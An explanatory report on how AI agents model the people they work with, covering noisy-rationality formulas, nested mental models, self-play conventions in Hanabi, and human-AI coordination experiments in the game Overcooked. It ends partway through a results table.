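# Why AI agents that work with people need models of human behaviour

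## What does it mean for an AI agent to model a person?

In artificial intelligence, a human model is any representation that an agent uses to predict or interpret what a person does. The agent may be a robot, a planning program or a language model that carries out tasks. Its human model may be a set of equations, a written profile or a pattern inside a neural network. The field long paid little attention to such models. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, pointed out that the field's famous successes either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers, or played against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. He argued that two people who share a task each form a rough model of the other's goals and abilities, and that an agent that joins a human team has to do the same.

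Suppose an AI assistant manages the calendar of the head of a research laboratory, and must choose which of five overlapping invitations she should accept for Tuesday at ten. The invitations list times, topics and attendees, but the right choice depends on facts about her, such as whether a student's deadline outranks a call with a funder, how much she minds crossing town, and which meetings she attends only out of duty. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns this situation into a test. It gives ten synthetic users priority principles that are hidden from the assistant, and generates a year of clashes for each user, 104 decisions in all, with feedback after every decision. When five events clashed, GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, chose the wrong one 35% of the time. Picking at random would be wrong 80% of the time, so the model inferred a good deal from job titles and context. But its error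 rate fell by only about 9% between the first quarter of the year and the last, so it learned little about the particular person.

The same is true of tasks other than managing a calendar. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests that they could handle correctly only by accounting for something the user had left unsaid, such as a privacy boundary or an accessibility need. The best model passed 48.3% of them. When an assistant has to negotiate with other people's assistants, it must also decide how much to reveal about the person it represents (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *CalBench*).

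### Forward and inverse models

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever is choosing, and the value of an action is the total reward the chooser can expect after taking it. These terms apply to the laboratory head as well as the assistant, because she also has a policy, even though nobody has written it down.

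Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two kinds of model that an engineer might want. A forward model predicts a person's actions from their goals, beliefs and situation. For example, if someone wants to finish a grant proposal by Friday and thinks the budget review is a formality, they will probably skip the review. An inverse model infers the goals or beliefs behind an action. If the person skipped the review, it might infer that the proposal matters more to them. An inverse model usually contains a forward model, because finding the goal that best explains an action means working out what a person with each possible goal would have done.

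Inferring mental states from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from mental states, because different mental states can produce the same behaviour. Someone who skips a review may find it pointless, or may wrongly believe that the organiser cancelled it. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) add in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* that an agent can't determine what someone wants from their behaviour without also knowing how that person plans.

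People constantly attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to reason about those people. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Ho and Griffiths describe it as inferring mental states, which an observer cannot see, from the behaviour they produce. In experiments they review, adults, children and even infants considered how much effort an action took when they judged what somebody wanted. By that logic, a meeting that the laboratory head crosses town to attend is better evidence of her priorities than one in the next room.

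### Noisy rationality

A forward model needs a rule for getting from values to actions. The usual alternative to assuming that people always take the best option is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that they choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of beta times its value, where beta is a constant (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). This rule allows for mistakes. If a model assumed that people always take the best option, a slip would have probability zero, and an inverse model built on that rule would discard the person's true goal the first time she clicked the wrong button.

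P(a) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Suppose that meeting a student is worth 2 to the laboratory head and the budget review is worth 1. At β = 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so she meets the student with probability 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 73%. At β = 3 the probability is 95%. At β = 0 it is 50%, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality, which is why *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the rationality constant.

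The formula depends only on differences in value, so options worth 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so an agent cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing by observing choices alone. Adding a third meeting to the clash lowers the probability of each of the other two but leaves their ratio unchanged. This property comes from an older principle in psychology, Luce's choice axiom.

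*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form by assuming only that a person's reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The one that adds no further assumptions is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out. That distribution is the formula above, with a larger shortfall corresponding to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when one knows little else, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the formula treats human errors as noise when they are often systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making, but proposes that β should vary with how reliable each human judgement is likely to be.

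The assistant can also use the same formula to infer goals from actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing an action is proportional to the goal's earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the action under that goal. Suppose the laboratory head's priority is either the proposal or her students. If the proposal comes first, a writing session is worth 2 to her and a student meeting 1. If students come first, the values are reversed. The assistant starts at 50% for each goal, and then she chooses the student meeting. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 73% if students come first and 27% if the proposal does, so the assistant now puts 73% on students. A second choice of a student meeting over writing raises this to 88%, and a third to 95%.

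With β = 3, a single choice would have been enough to reach 95%. The constant therefore also affects how quickly the agent draws conclusions about someone, and an agent that overestimates her consistency will be sure of her goals too soon. Earlier evidence for a different goal slows the agent down. If the assistant had begun at 80% for the proposal, one student meeting would have raised the probability for students only from 20% to 40%. If she had taken a call that is worth the same under both goals, the assistant would have learned nothing about her goals.

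*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) uses a shortcut that directly compares the exponentials across goals. The shortcut gives the same answer as Bayes' rule when the goals start out equally likely and the exponentials for each goal add up to the same total, as they do here.

### The person's model of the agent

The laboratory head also models the assistant while it models her. She may have concluded, for instance, that it never moves a student meeting. Kambhampati's framework uses four models to keep track of this. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) explains the notation. The superscript shows whom the model describes and the subscript shows who holds it, with R for the agent (from "robot") and H for the human. The subscript is omitted when a model describes its holder.

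| Model | Describes | Held by | In the calendar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mᴿ | the agent | the agent | The assistant can move any meeting and gives priority to writing time |
| Mᴴ | the person | the person | She wants to finish the proposal by Friday |
| Mᴴᵣ | the person | the agent | The assistant's estimate that students come first |
| Mᴿₕ | the agent | the person | Her belief that the assistant never moves a student meeting |

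The agent can only estimate Mᴿₕ, because it is in the person's head. That estimate is a second-order model, meaning a model of what the person believes about the agent. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that each party can carry out plans drawn from its own model, whereas its model of the other party holds only expectations and may include things the other party cannot do. For example, the laboratory head might expect the assistant to telephone a colleague when it has no way to make calls.

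The agent uses its model of the person (Mᴴᵣ) to predict what she will do, so that it can help or keep out of her way. It uses the second-order model to make its own behaviour comprehensible to her, by estimating what she expects of it and therefore when it will surprise her. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. In an example of Kambhampati's, a search-and-rescue robot and its human commander start with the same map, and then the robot finds that debris has blocked the shortest route. The robot takes a sensible detour, which looks like a mistake to the commander, who still has the old map. The robot could know everything about the commander's goals and still fail to predict this reaction, because it also needs an estimate of what the commander thinks the robot knows.

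In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a program that learns from a human teacher and keeps estimating what the teacher thinks it has learned. The teacher has a rule for sorting cards into two bins and places cards one at a time until the program has worked out the rule. When the estimate differs from what the program has learned, the program tells the teacher which rule she seems to be teaching and which other rule is still possible. In a study with 30 participants, this feedback led people to choose more informative cards.

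Mathematically, an agent could go on to model what the person thinks the agent thinks about her, and so on without limit. Zahedi and colleagues observe that people rarely reason through many such layers, and that most research avoids them too. Another reason to avoid them is that each layer multiplies the possibilities to compute. Callaghan and colleagues, for example, used a nested model to keep track of beliefs but did not try to compute an optimal plan from it. Researchers use the term "mutual theory of mind" for cases where both sides model each other and revise their models from feedback. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) applies the term to conversations between users and chatbots.

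### Four levels of user model

Human models also differ in how much initiative they credit the person with. Çelikok and colleagues sort them into four levels.

1. **A fixed model.** The designers decide in advance how users behave, for example that professors refuse meetings before nine. Such a model can be very elaborate, but it does not change with anything that this user does.
2. **A passive profile.** The system learns the user's tastes from her responses and reads each response as a plain report of what she likes. Many recommendation systems work this way.
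3. **A planning user.** The model allows for her looking ahead and acting on beliefs. She may accept a dull committee meeting because it will get her a laboratory room next month, where a passive profile would record a fondness for committees. This level treats the system itself as a fixed part of her surroundings.
4. **A user who also models the system.** She knows that the assistant learns from her answers, and chooses her answers accordingly. She might decline a coffee that she would have enjoyed, because accepting would fill her afternoons with coffees.

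The noisy-rationality formula can serve at any of the higher levels, but "value" covers different things at each. At level two it is how much she likes the meeting, and at level four it includes what the assistant will do next week as a result of her answer. Level four also uses the second-order model, since the system's model of the user contains her model of the system. Çelikok and colleagues say that the right level depends on the application, though in a small study of a word-guessing game, people did better with a level-four system than with a level-two one.

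### Explicit and implicit models

Some AI agents keep their model of a person as text that people can read. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that watches what a user does on a computer and writes statements about her in ordinary language. It gives each statement a degree of confidence, which it revises as it gets more evidence. It can infer from a message thread with a friend, for example, that she is preparing for a wedding. Li and colleagues gave their calendar assistant a similar written memory of strategies, such as whose invitations take priority, and trained it on whether its choices were right. Its average error rate was 55% lower than the strongest alternative's. The memory alone does not explain this gain, because a method that added memory without this training still chose wrongly 40% of the time.

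A neural network can also develop a model of its partner without being designed to. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained networks to play Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soup together. The partners were programs that differed in how fast they worked at each of two jobs, and the network could assign its partner a job. Its only training signal was the soup delivered. The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical readouts, to look for the partner's speeds in the network's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as it went on. They did markedly worse on a network that had played with the same range of partners but could not assign the jobs. Partners that differ only in speed are much simpler than people, but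 the result shows that an agent may have a partner model even if its design has no component for one.

It is harder to establish what a large language model represents about its user. A probe may predict a user's age from the model's internal states simply because she mentioned her grandchildren. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the results of four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with what the input text alone would predict. Some of the claims held up, while the text largely accounted for others. Changing the internal state and observing the output is a more direct test. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three language models and found that changing a model's estimate of the user changed its answers even when the prompt stayed the same. In one example, lowering the user's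 inferred income shifted the travel recommendations towards cheaper options.

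## Why would an AI agent need to predict people in order to work with them?

The case for giving agents human models rests on three premises.

1. In joint work, the result depends on what the person does as well as on what the agent does.
2. People often act differently from how the agent would act in their place.
3. An agent that expects the wrong thing of its partner can get a bad result, even if it plans perfectly from that expectation.

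If all three are true, the agent needs some representation of what people actually do.

In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, the roboticist Anca Dragan describes how working with a person changes what a robot maximises. A robot working alone looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, U(πR). When it works with a person, the utility also depends on the person's policy, πH, so the robot has to maximise U(πR, πH) while controlling only πR. It cannot compare two of its own policies without assuming something about πH. So an agent with no explicit human model still makes assumptions about people, often that they will stay out of its way or act as it would.

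You can usually tell whether a task has this structure by looking at it, but whether people act differently from the agent is an empirical question. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this by recording people playing the cooking game Overcooked with several agents and measuring how well different models predicted the people's moves. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves predicted people poorly, while a model trained to copy human players did reasonably well. Once a task's payoffs are known, the harm from wrong expectations can be calculated, but how many real tasks have payoffs that make them harmful is also an empirical question.

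### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Carroll and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two small games. In each, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains, the person loses. The agent assumes that the person will always choose what is worst for the agent. Going right leads to a score of 3 or 7, which guarantees the agent at least 3, more than going left guarantees. The agent goes right, the person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7.

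In the second game, both players receive the same score. Going left leads to 8 or 1. The agent goes left because it assumes that the person, who also wants the 8, will choose it. She makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst result in the game.

In both games, the agent assumes that the person plays perfectly. This is the most pessimistic assumption it could make about an opponent, whose mistakes help the agent, but the most optimistic one about a partner, whose mistakes hurt it.

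The same contrast explains why AI could master chess, Go and poker without studying people. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can learn through self-play, by playing against copies of itself. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. A model of the opponent might help the agent win by more, but the agent does not need one to avoid losing on average. This guarantee disappears when a game involves cooperation, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

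*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports on DORA, an agent that learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play, without human data. Diplomacy is a game of conquest, and in the "no-press" version players cannot talk. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, which is purely competitive. In the full seven-player game, where players need each other's support, a single DORA among agents trained on human games did no better than average. Weak play does not explain this result, even though the larger game is harder, because one of those agents among copies of DORA lost by a wide margin. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked well among players who shared it.

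How much the agent loses by being optimistic depends on what else it could have done. Suppose the agent in the shared-payoff game also has a safe option, worth 5 whatever the person does. If she coordinates with probability p, aiming for the 8 is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 only when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

The calendar assistant from the previous section could either move the laboratory head's meetings to clear all of Friday morning or leave her several scattered free hours. Clearing the morning is worth 8 if she writes her proposal then and 1 if she lets visitors fill the time, while the scattered hours are worth 5 either way. If there is a 70% chance that she would use the morning to write, clearing it is worth 5.9 on average, so the assistant should do it. If the chance is only 40%, clearing it is worth 3.8 on average. An assistant that assumes she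 will write clears the morning in both cases, and in the second it loses an average of 1.2 compared with leaving the scattered hours.

A rough model is often enough, because any estimate of p on the correct side of 57% leads to the right choice. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a morning of visitors were worth 4 rather than 1, the assistant would need only a 25% chance that she would write.

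Occasional slips are unlikely to bring p down to 57%. Under the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, a person choosing between outcomes worth 8 and 1 to her would pick the better one 99.9% of the time. For her to pick it only 57% of the time, β would have to be about 0.04, meaning she chooses almost at random. When people fail to coordinate in a case like this, they more likely want something else or don't know what the agent is trying to do. An agent can't solve either problem by assuming people are a little careless.

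A wrong expectation also does less harm if the agent can correct it in time. In both of Carroll and colleagues' games the agent moves only once, so it has no chance to do this. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a study in which 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. One version of the robot worked out the best joint plan at the start and carried out its share regardless of what the person did. Another recalculated the plan each time the person reached a target, and its teams finished significantly faster. Both versions assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan, so even this crude model was useful when the robot kept updating its plan.

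Frequent replanning does not always make up for a bad model of the partner. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner in the game Overcooked that recalculated after every step, and it still did far worse with a simulated human than with a copy of itself. Much of the gap seemed to arise because the planner expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when people are much slower.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

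People and agents can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Many tasks have several equally good solutions, like driving on the left or on the right, and the partners only need to choose the same one, a choice known as a convention.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score 1 point if they choose the same one. When an agent trains with a copy of itself (self-play), both copies start by choosing more or less at random. Eventually they happen to match, say on the fourth lever, and the reward makes both more likely to choose it again, until they choose it every time and always score 1. But an agent trained separately may have settled on the seventh lever, and the two agents will score nothing together.

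Now suppose that one of the levers is worth only 0.9. It is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who think about the problem in the same way can both choose it and score 0.9. If they each chose at random among the other nine, they would match one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents trained by self-play don't choose the 0.9 lever, because two copies that train together can score more by settling on any of the others. In the experiment, self-play agents scored 1 with the partners they had trained with and failed completely with separately trained ones.

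The card game Hanabi poses the same problem in a more complex form. The players are a team, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They communicate through a limited supply of hints. A hint tells another player which of her cards have a certain colour or number, for instance that her second and fourth cards are red. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

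People usually read more into a hint than its literal content. According to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), if some of the stacks are ready for a two, most players who hear that their leftmost card is a two will assume they can play it. The player who gives the hint has to predict how the other will act on it, and the player who receives it has to work out why it was given.

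Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that averaged 24.17 points out of 25 when playing with each other. These agents also read more into hints than their literal meaning, but they used their own convention. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the other player's newest card was playable, whatever its colour, and the other player responded by playing that card in over 80% of cases. This code is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and a single hint is enough for them to know to play it. About 40% of the information that the agents had about their hands came from conventions rather than from the literal meaning of hints or from counting cards.

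If a person joined this team, the agent might tell her, truthfully, that her second card is red. She would naturally conclude that she should play that card, but the agent meant for her to play her newest one. She would play the wrong card and use up one of the team's three mistakes, even though she had reasoned sensibly and the agent had followed a code that works almost perfectly with its usual partners.

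Hu and colleagues measured how poorly such codes work with new partners. They trained twelve self-play agents by the same method, with small differences in network design and random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with each other.

Twenty members of a board game club then played with two agents. One was a strong self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself, so those versions must have shared some of its conventions. With people it averaged only 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had made three mistakes. This suggests that an agent that plays well with other machines can still be a poor partner for people.

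The other agent trained with other-play, a method in which the two copies see the game with its colours shuffled differently. "Red" for one may be "blue" for the other, so it is much harder for them to give a particular colour a secret meaning. This agent averaged 15.75 points with people, without any data about how people play. This exposes a gap in the argument, because an agent can become a better partner by giving up habits that a stranger could not share, without learning what strangers actually do. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) takes a related approach by training an agent with a varied set of artificial partners.

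Even so, these methods rely on assumptions about the partner, such as that she will not know which of several equivalent options the agent has picked. Such assumptions are a very thin human model, in this report's broad sense of the term. They leave room for improvement, since 45% of the other-play agent's games with people still ended in three mistakes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent could predict people accurately, it would only need to learn the best response to them.

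Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example of a convention. An agent that learned to communicate purely through self-play would almost certainly not speak English. Today's language models speak English because they learned from human writing, which may also have taught them other human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) includes a turn in which a language model playing Hanabi gave a "white" hint to a player who held a playable white 1. Its stated reason was that the hint would identify this card as safe to play, which is how a person would normally interpret it.

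### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines must be able to predict their human partners is older than these experiments. By 2004, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, were applying lessons from human teams to automation. They held that joint activity has four requirements:

- The participants agree, often tacitly, to work together, and they signal if they intend to stop.
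- They can predict one another's actions.
- They can direct one another, so that each can change what the other does when priorities shift.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that they share.

On this view, prediction matters because nobody can plan their part of a closely linked task without knowing what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience. Organisations with high staff turnover use fixed procedures instead, which suggests that a detailed model of each partner is only one way to predict what they will do. The researchers also cautioned that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it may be for the operator to predict.

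Dragan argued that robots that interact with people should plan with models of cognition, just as robots that handle objects plan with models of physics. Treating people as moving obstacles is not enough, because they think about the robot and react to it. For example, a driver who sees a car merging in front of her will brake.

Kambhampati brought the argument to the wider field in his February 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He credited Barbara Grosz, whose own presidential address in 1994 was about collaborative systems. He said that early AI programs that involved people mostly used them to make up for the programs' limitations, and left them to learn how the programs worked. He called instead for AI systems that take account of people.

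People can adapt to the agent instead, and this partly works. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people learned which paths a self-play agent stuck to and kept out of its way. But this takes effort and practice, and people have to do it again for every agent that behaves differently.

Çelikok and colleagues argued that forming models of each other would solve both AI's failure to understand people and people's failure to understand AI. Someone who can anticipate her partner can also choose actions that will make sense to him. In Hanabi, for example, a player who knows how her partner reads hints can both interpret his hints and give ones he will understand.

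The claim is too strong if it means that a single model is enough for both purposes. The search-and-rescue robot could know its commander's goals and still confuse the commander by taking a detour. Research on legible behaviour, meaning behaviour that lets an observer quickly infer the agent's goal, therefore treats being understood as a separate problem.

### Where the argument does not apply

The argument that an agent needs to predict people is weak when the agent and the person hardly depend on each other. An agent that searches an archive overnight does not need to predict when its user will make coffee, although it may still need to know what she wants from the archive.

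In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks that require cooperation from tasks that one party could complete alone. They also propose measuring how much two players rely on each other by counting the times one player's action makes a later action by the other possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. Each instance must contribute to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup, and just passing it back and forth does not count.

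In many Overcooked kitchens, one player can make and deliver soup while the other stands idle. When Biswas and colleagues paired people with leading agents designed to cooperate with strangers, the teammates consistently relied on each other very little. The agents often failed to respond to partners who were trying to cooperate, and a high score did not reliably indicate good teamwork. A person can also raise the score by working around an unhelpful agent. Because such a task requires little understanding of people, a good result on it is poor evidence either that the agent has that understanding or that agents can work with people without it.

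Prediction also matters less when the agent's own skill decides the result. Mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, even though the agents trained by methods like self-play. Carroll and colleagues point out that the agents may have played well enough individually to make up for any lack of coordination.

Researchers can use chess to separate skill from compatibility, because they can change how much a strong player depends on a weak one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of team chess in which each side has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays. The weak engine is Maia, which imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The standard strong engine is Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's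 AlphaZero.

Hamade and colleagues built an engine that looks a short way ahead and allows for Maia possibly making the next move. It took only 14% of the points against Leela in ordinary chess, but 66% in team chess, with Maia as the weak player on both sides. Another of their engines scored less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess, but 60% in a variant where the strong engine chooses which type of piece to move and Maia chooses the move.

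When the researchers gave Maia the strong engine's role as well, the advantage did not appear, which suggests that the result was not simply a weaker engine suiting a weaker partner. Some of the gain came from exploiting the weak player on the other side rather than from better teamwork. Maia is also a program that imitates people, and real partners might respond differently. But the rules of chess stayed the same and Leela was always the better player. It lost its advantage when half of its side's moves depended on a partner whose mistakes it had not planned for.

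## Do agents trained with models of people cooperate better with them?

Agents trained with models of people cooperate better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves. But since 2021, researchers have built agents that do even better without using any recordings of people, so it is less clear that the human model causes the improvement. Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, the cooking game described in earlier sections. Researchers use it to study zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with partners an agent never met in training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use the game for this purpose.

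### The original experiment

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the game, in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute. The five kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways:

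- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.
- **Forced Coordination** puts the onions and plates on one side of a counter and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make a soup alone.
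- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop, where passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them round.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and used each half to train a human model by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. Each model takes in features of the situation, such as where the nearest onion is, and gives a probability for each of the six possible moves. Training raises the probability of the moves that people made.

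The agent trained by playing repeated games with one of the two models and learning by trial and error what scored well. The researchers kept the second model to stand in for a person in tests, so that an agent could not succeed just by exploiting the quirks of its training partner. In most kitchens, they started the agent on self-play and introduced the human model gradually, because agents that trained with a competent human model from the start tended to let it do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves.

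When paired with the second model, this agent scored far higher than agents trained by self-play. The researchers also tried using a cloned model as the agent itself. It tended to score higher than the self-play agents but lower than the agent trained to work with a cloned model.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, which had trained by self-play, in a small population of agents, or with the human model. The type of agent made a significant difference to the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). If the three types were equally good, differences this large would turn up in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than each of the others.

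The agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this was partly because real people adapt to an agent that sticks to its own strategy. The agent was ahead in three kitchens, and in some cases beat pairs of people, but in the other two it did about as well as the better of its rivals. The researchers suspect that the human model caused the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the cloned models were poor and had scored well below real people even when paired with themselves.

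The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way, rather than trying to score. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). An agent that works with the public will also meet people who test it.

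Carroll and colleagues also noticed differences in how the agents played. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually went in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way, whereas the agent trained with the human model sometimes led and sometimes followed.

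A second experiment shows what can happen when an agent relies too heavily on its human model. The agent searched ahead for the best sequence of moves, using a cloned model to predict its partner's replies. It did well when that model was an exact copy of its partner. When it planned with the first cloned model but played with the second, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The two models came from recordings of similar people in the same kitchen, so they should have been much closer to each other than either was to a new person. However, the failure was partly due to the set-up. To make the planning manageable, the researchers had each model always choose its most probable move, so nothing random could break the loop.

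### Was it the human data or the variety?

Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their main result. A cloned human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider variety of situations. This variety, rather than the model's resemblance to a person, may have made the agent a better partner.

The researchers thought this unlikely for two reasons. Agents trained in a population should also be more robust, but they had the same trouble with people. Planners can handle any situation, but they also did badly with a simulated human. The first reason is weak, because the population had only three members, all learning together, and may have contained little variety. The researchers left the possibility open and suggested testing it by training one agent to play in arbitrary kitchens, so that self-play might force it to learn more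 general ways of coordinating.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a varied set of artificial partners could replace human data. Their two-stage method is called fictitious co-play.

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random settings so that they may develop different conventions. They save three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it has reached half its final score, and one from the end.
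2. They train a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The pool varies in both convention and skill, and the variation in skill was essential. When the researchers left out the earlier versions, the number of soups that the agent and a cloned human model delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7. With an untrained partner, it fell from 8.6 to 1.0. One likely reason is that people in this game stand still much of the time. Fully trained agents rarely do, so an agent that has trained only with skilled partners has little practice with partners that stand still.

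The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with several types of agent. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a cloned human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the others, although the preference over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = .047). As in the earlier study, the human-model agent did better than a self-play agent.

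This supports the idea that variety matters more than human data, but the comparison was uneven. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded human games per kitchen, half of which they used to train the partner model, whereas the original study had about 16. They therefore compared a single rough imitation of people with 96 artificial partners. They cite other work in which agents trained with several cloned models cooperated more robustly than those trained with one, and suggest that combining human data with variety might work better than either alone.

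Another of their results suggests that human data can improve something the score does not measure. An agent trained without human data, in a population of 32, delivered about as many soups with people as the human-model agent did, but people clearly preferred the human-model agent (p = .003).

*Partners with preferences of their own.* All the partners in a fictitious co-play pool have trained to earn the same points, so they differ in skill but not in goals. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show why this is a problem. They designed a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but onion soup is more efficient because the tomatoes are far away. Every agent in the pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person chose to make tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool spoiled it by adding onions.

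Their solution is to give the artificial partners hidden rewards. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight:

hidden reward = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

Each event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. A partner with a high weight for tomatoes and a negative weight for onions will make tomato soup even though that soup scores less. For each set of weights, the researchers train a pair of agents, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the game's score. They combine partners that behave differently from each other with others trained on the game's score, then train the final agent with this pool.

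The new agent averaged 278 points when its partner was a simple program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, while three agents trained with conventional pools averaged between 16 and 23 with the same partner. Its advantage was smaller in tests with 60 volunteers. It scored about the same as the others in the two easier onion-only kitchens, but did significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

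This method uses no recordings of people, but it does use knowledge about them. The designers assume that people may care about things other than the score, and they choose which events might matter to them. The pool of partners is therefore also a model of human behaviour, though it describes what people might do rather than what they usually do.

### Training in many kitchens

An agent can fail with a new partner even when the task doesn't require them to agree on anything beforehand. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could always guess the animal correctly without any agreement with Alice. But if the two learn by self-play, Alice settles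 on particular buttons, and Bob never learns what to do when other bulbs light up. He then fails with a new Alice who presses a different button.

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has this cause, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. They then trained ten more the same way, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not develop shared conventions with each other. The table shows the agents' average scores with their own training partner and with the other agents in their group.

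| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, other agents | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
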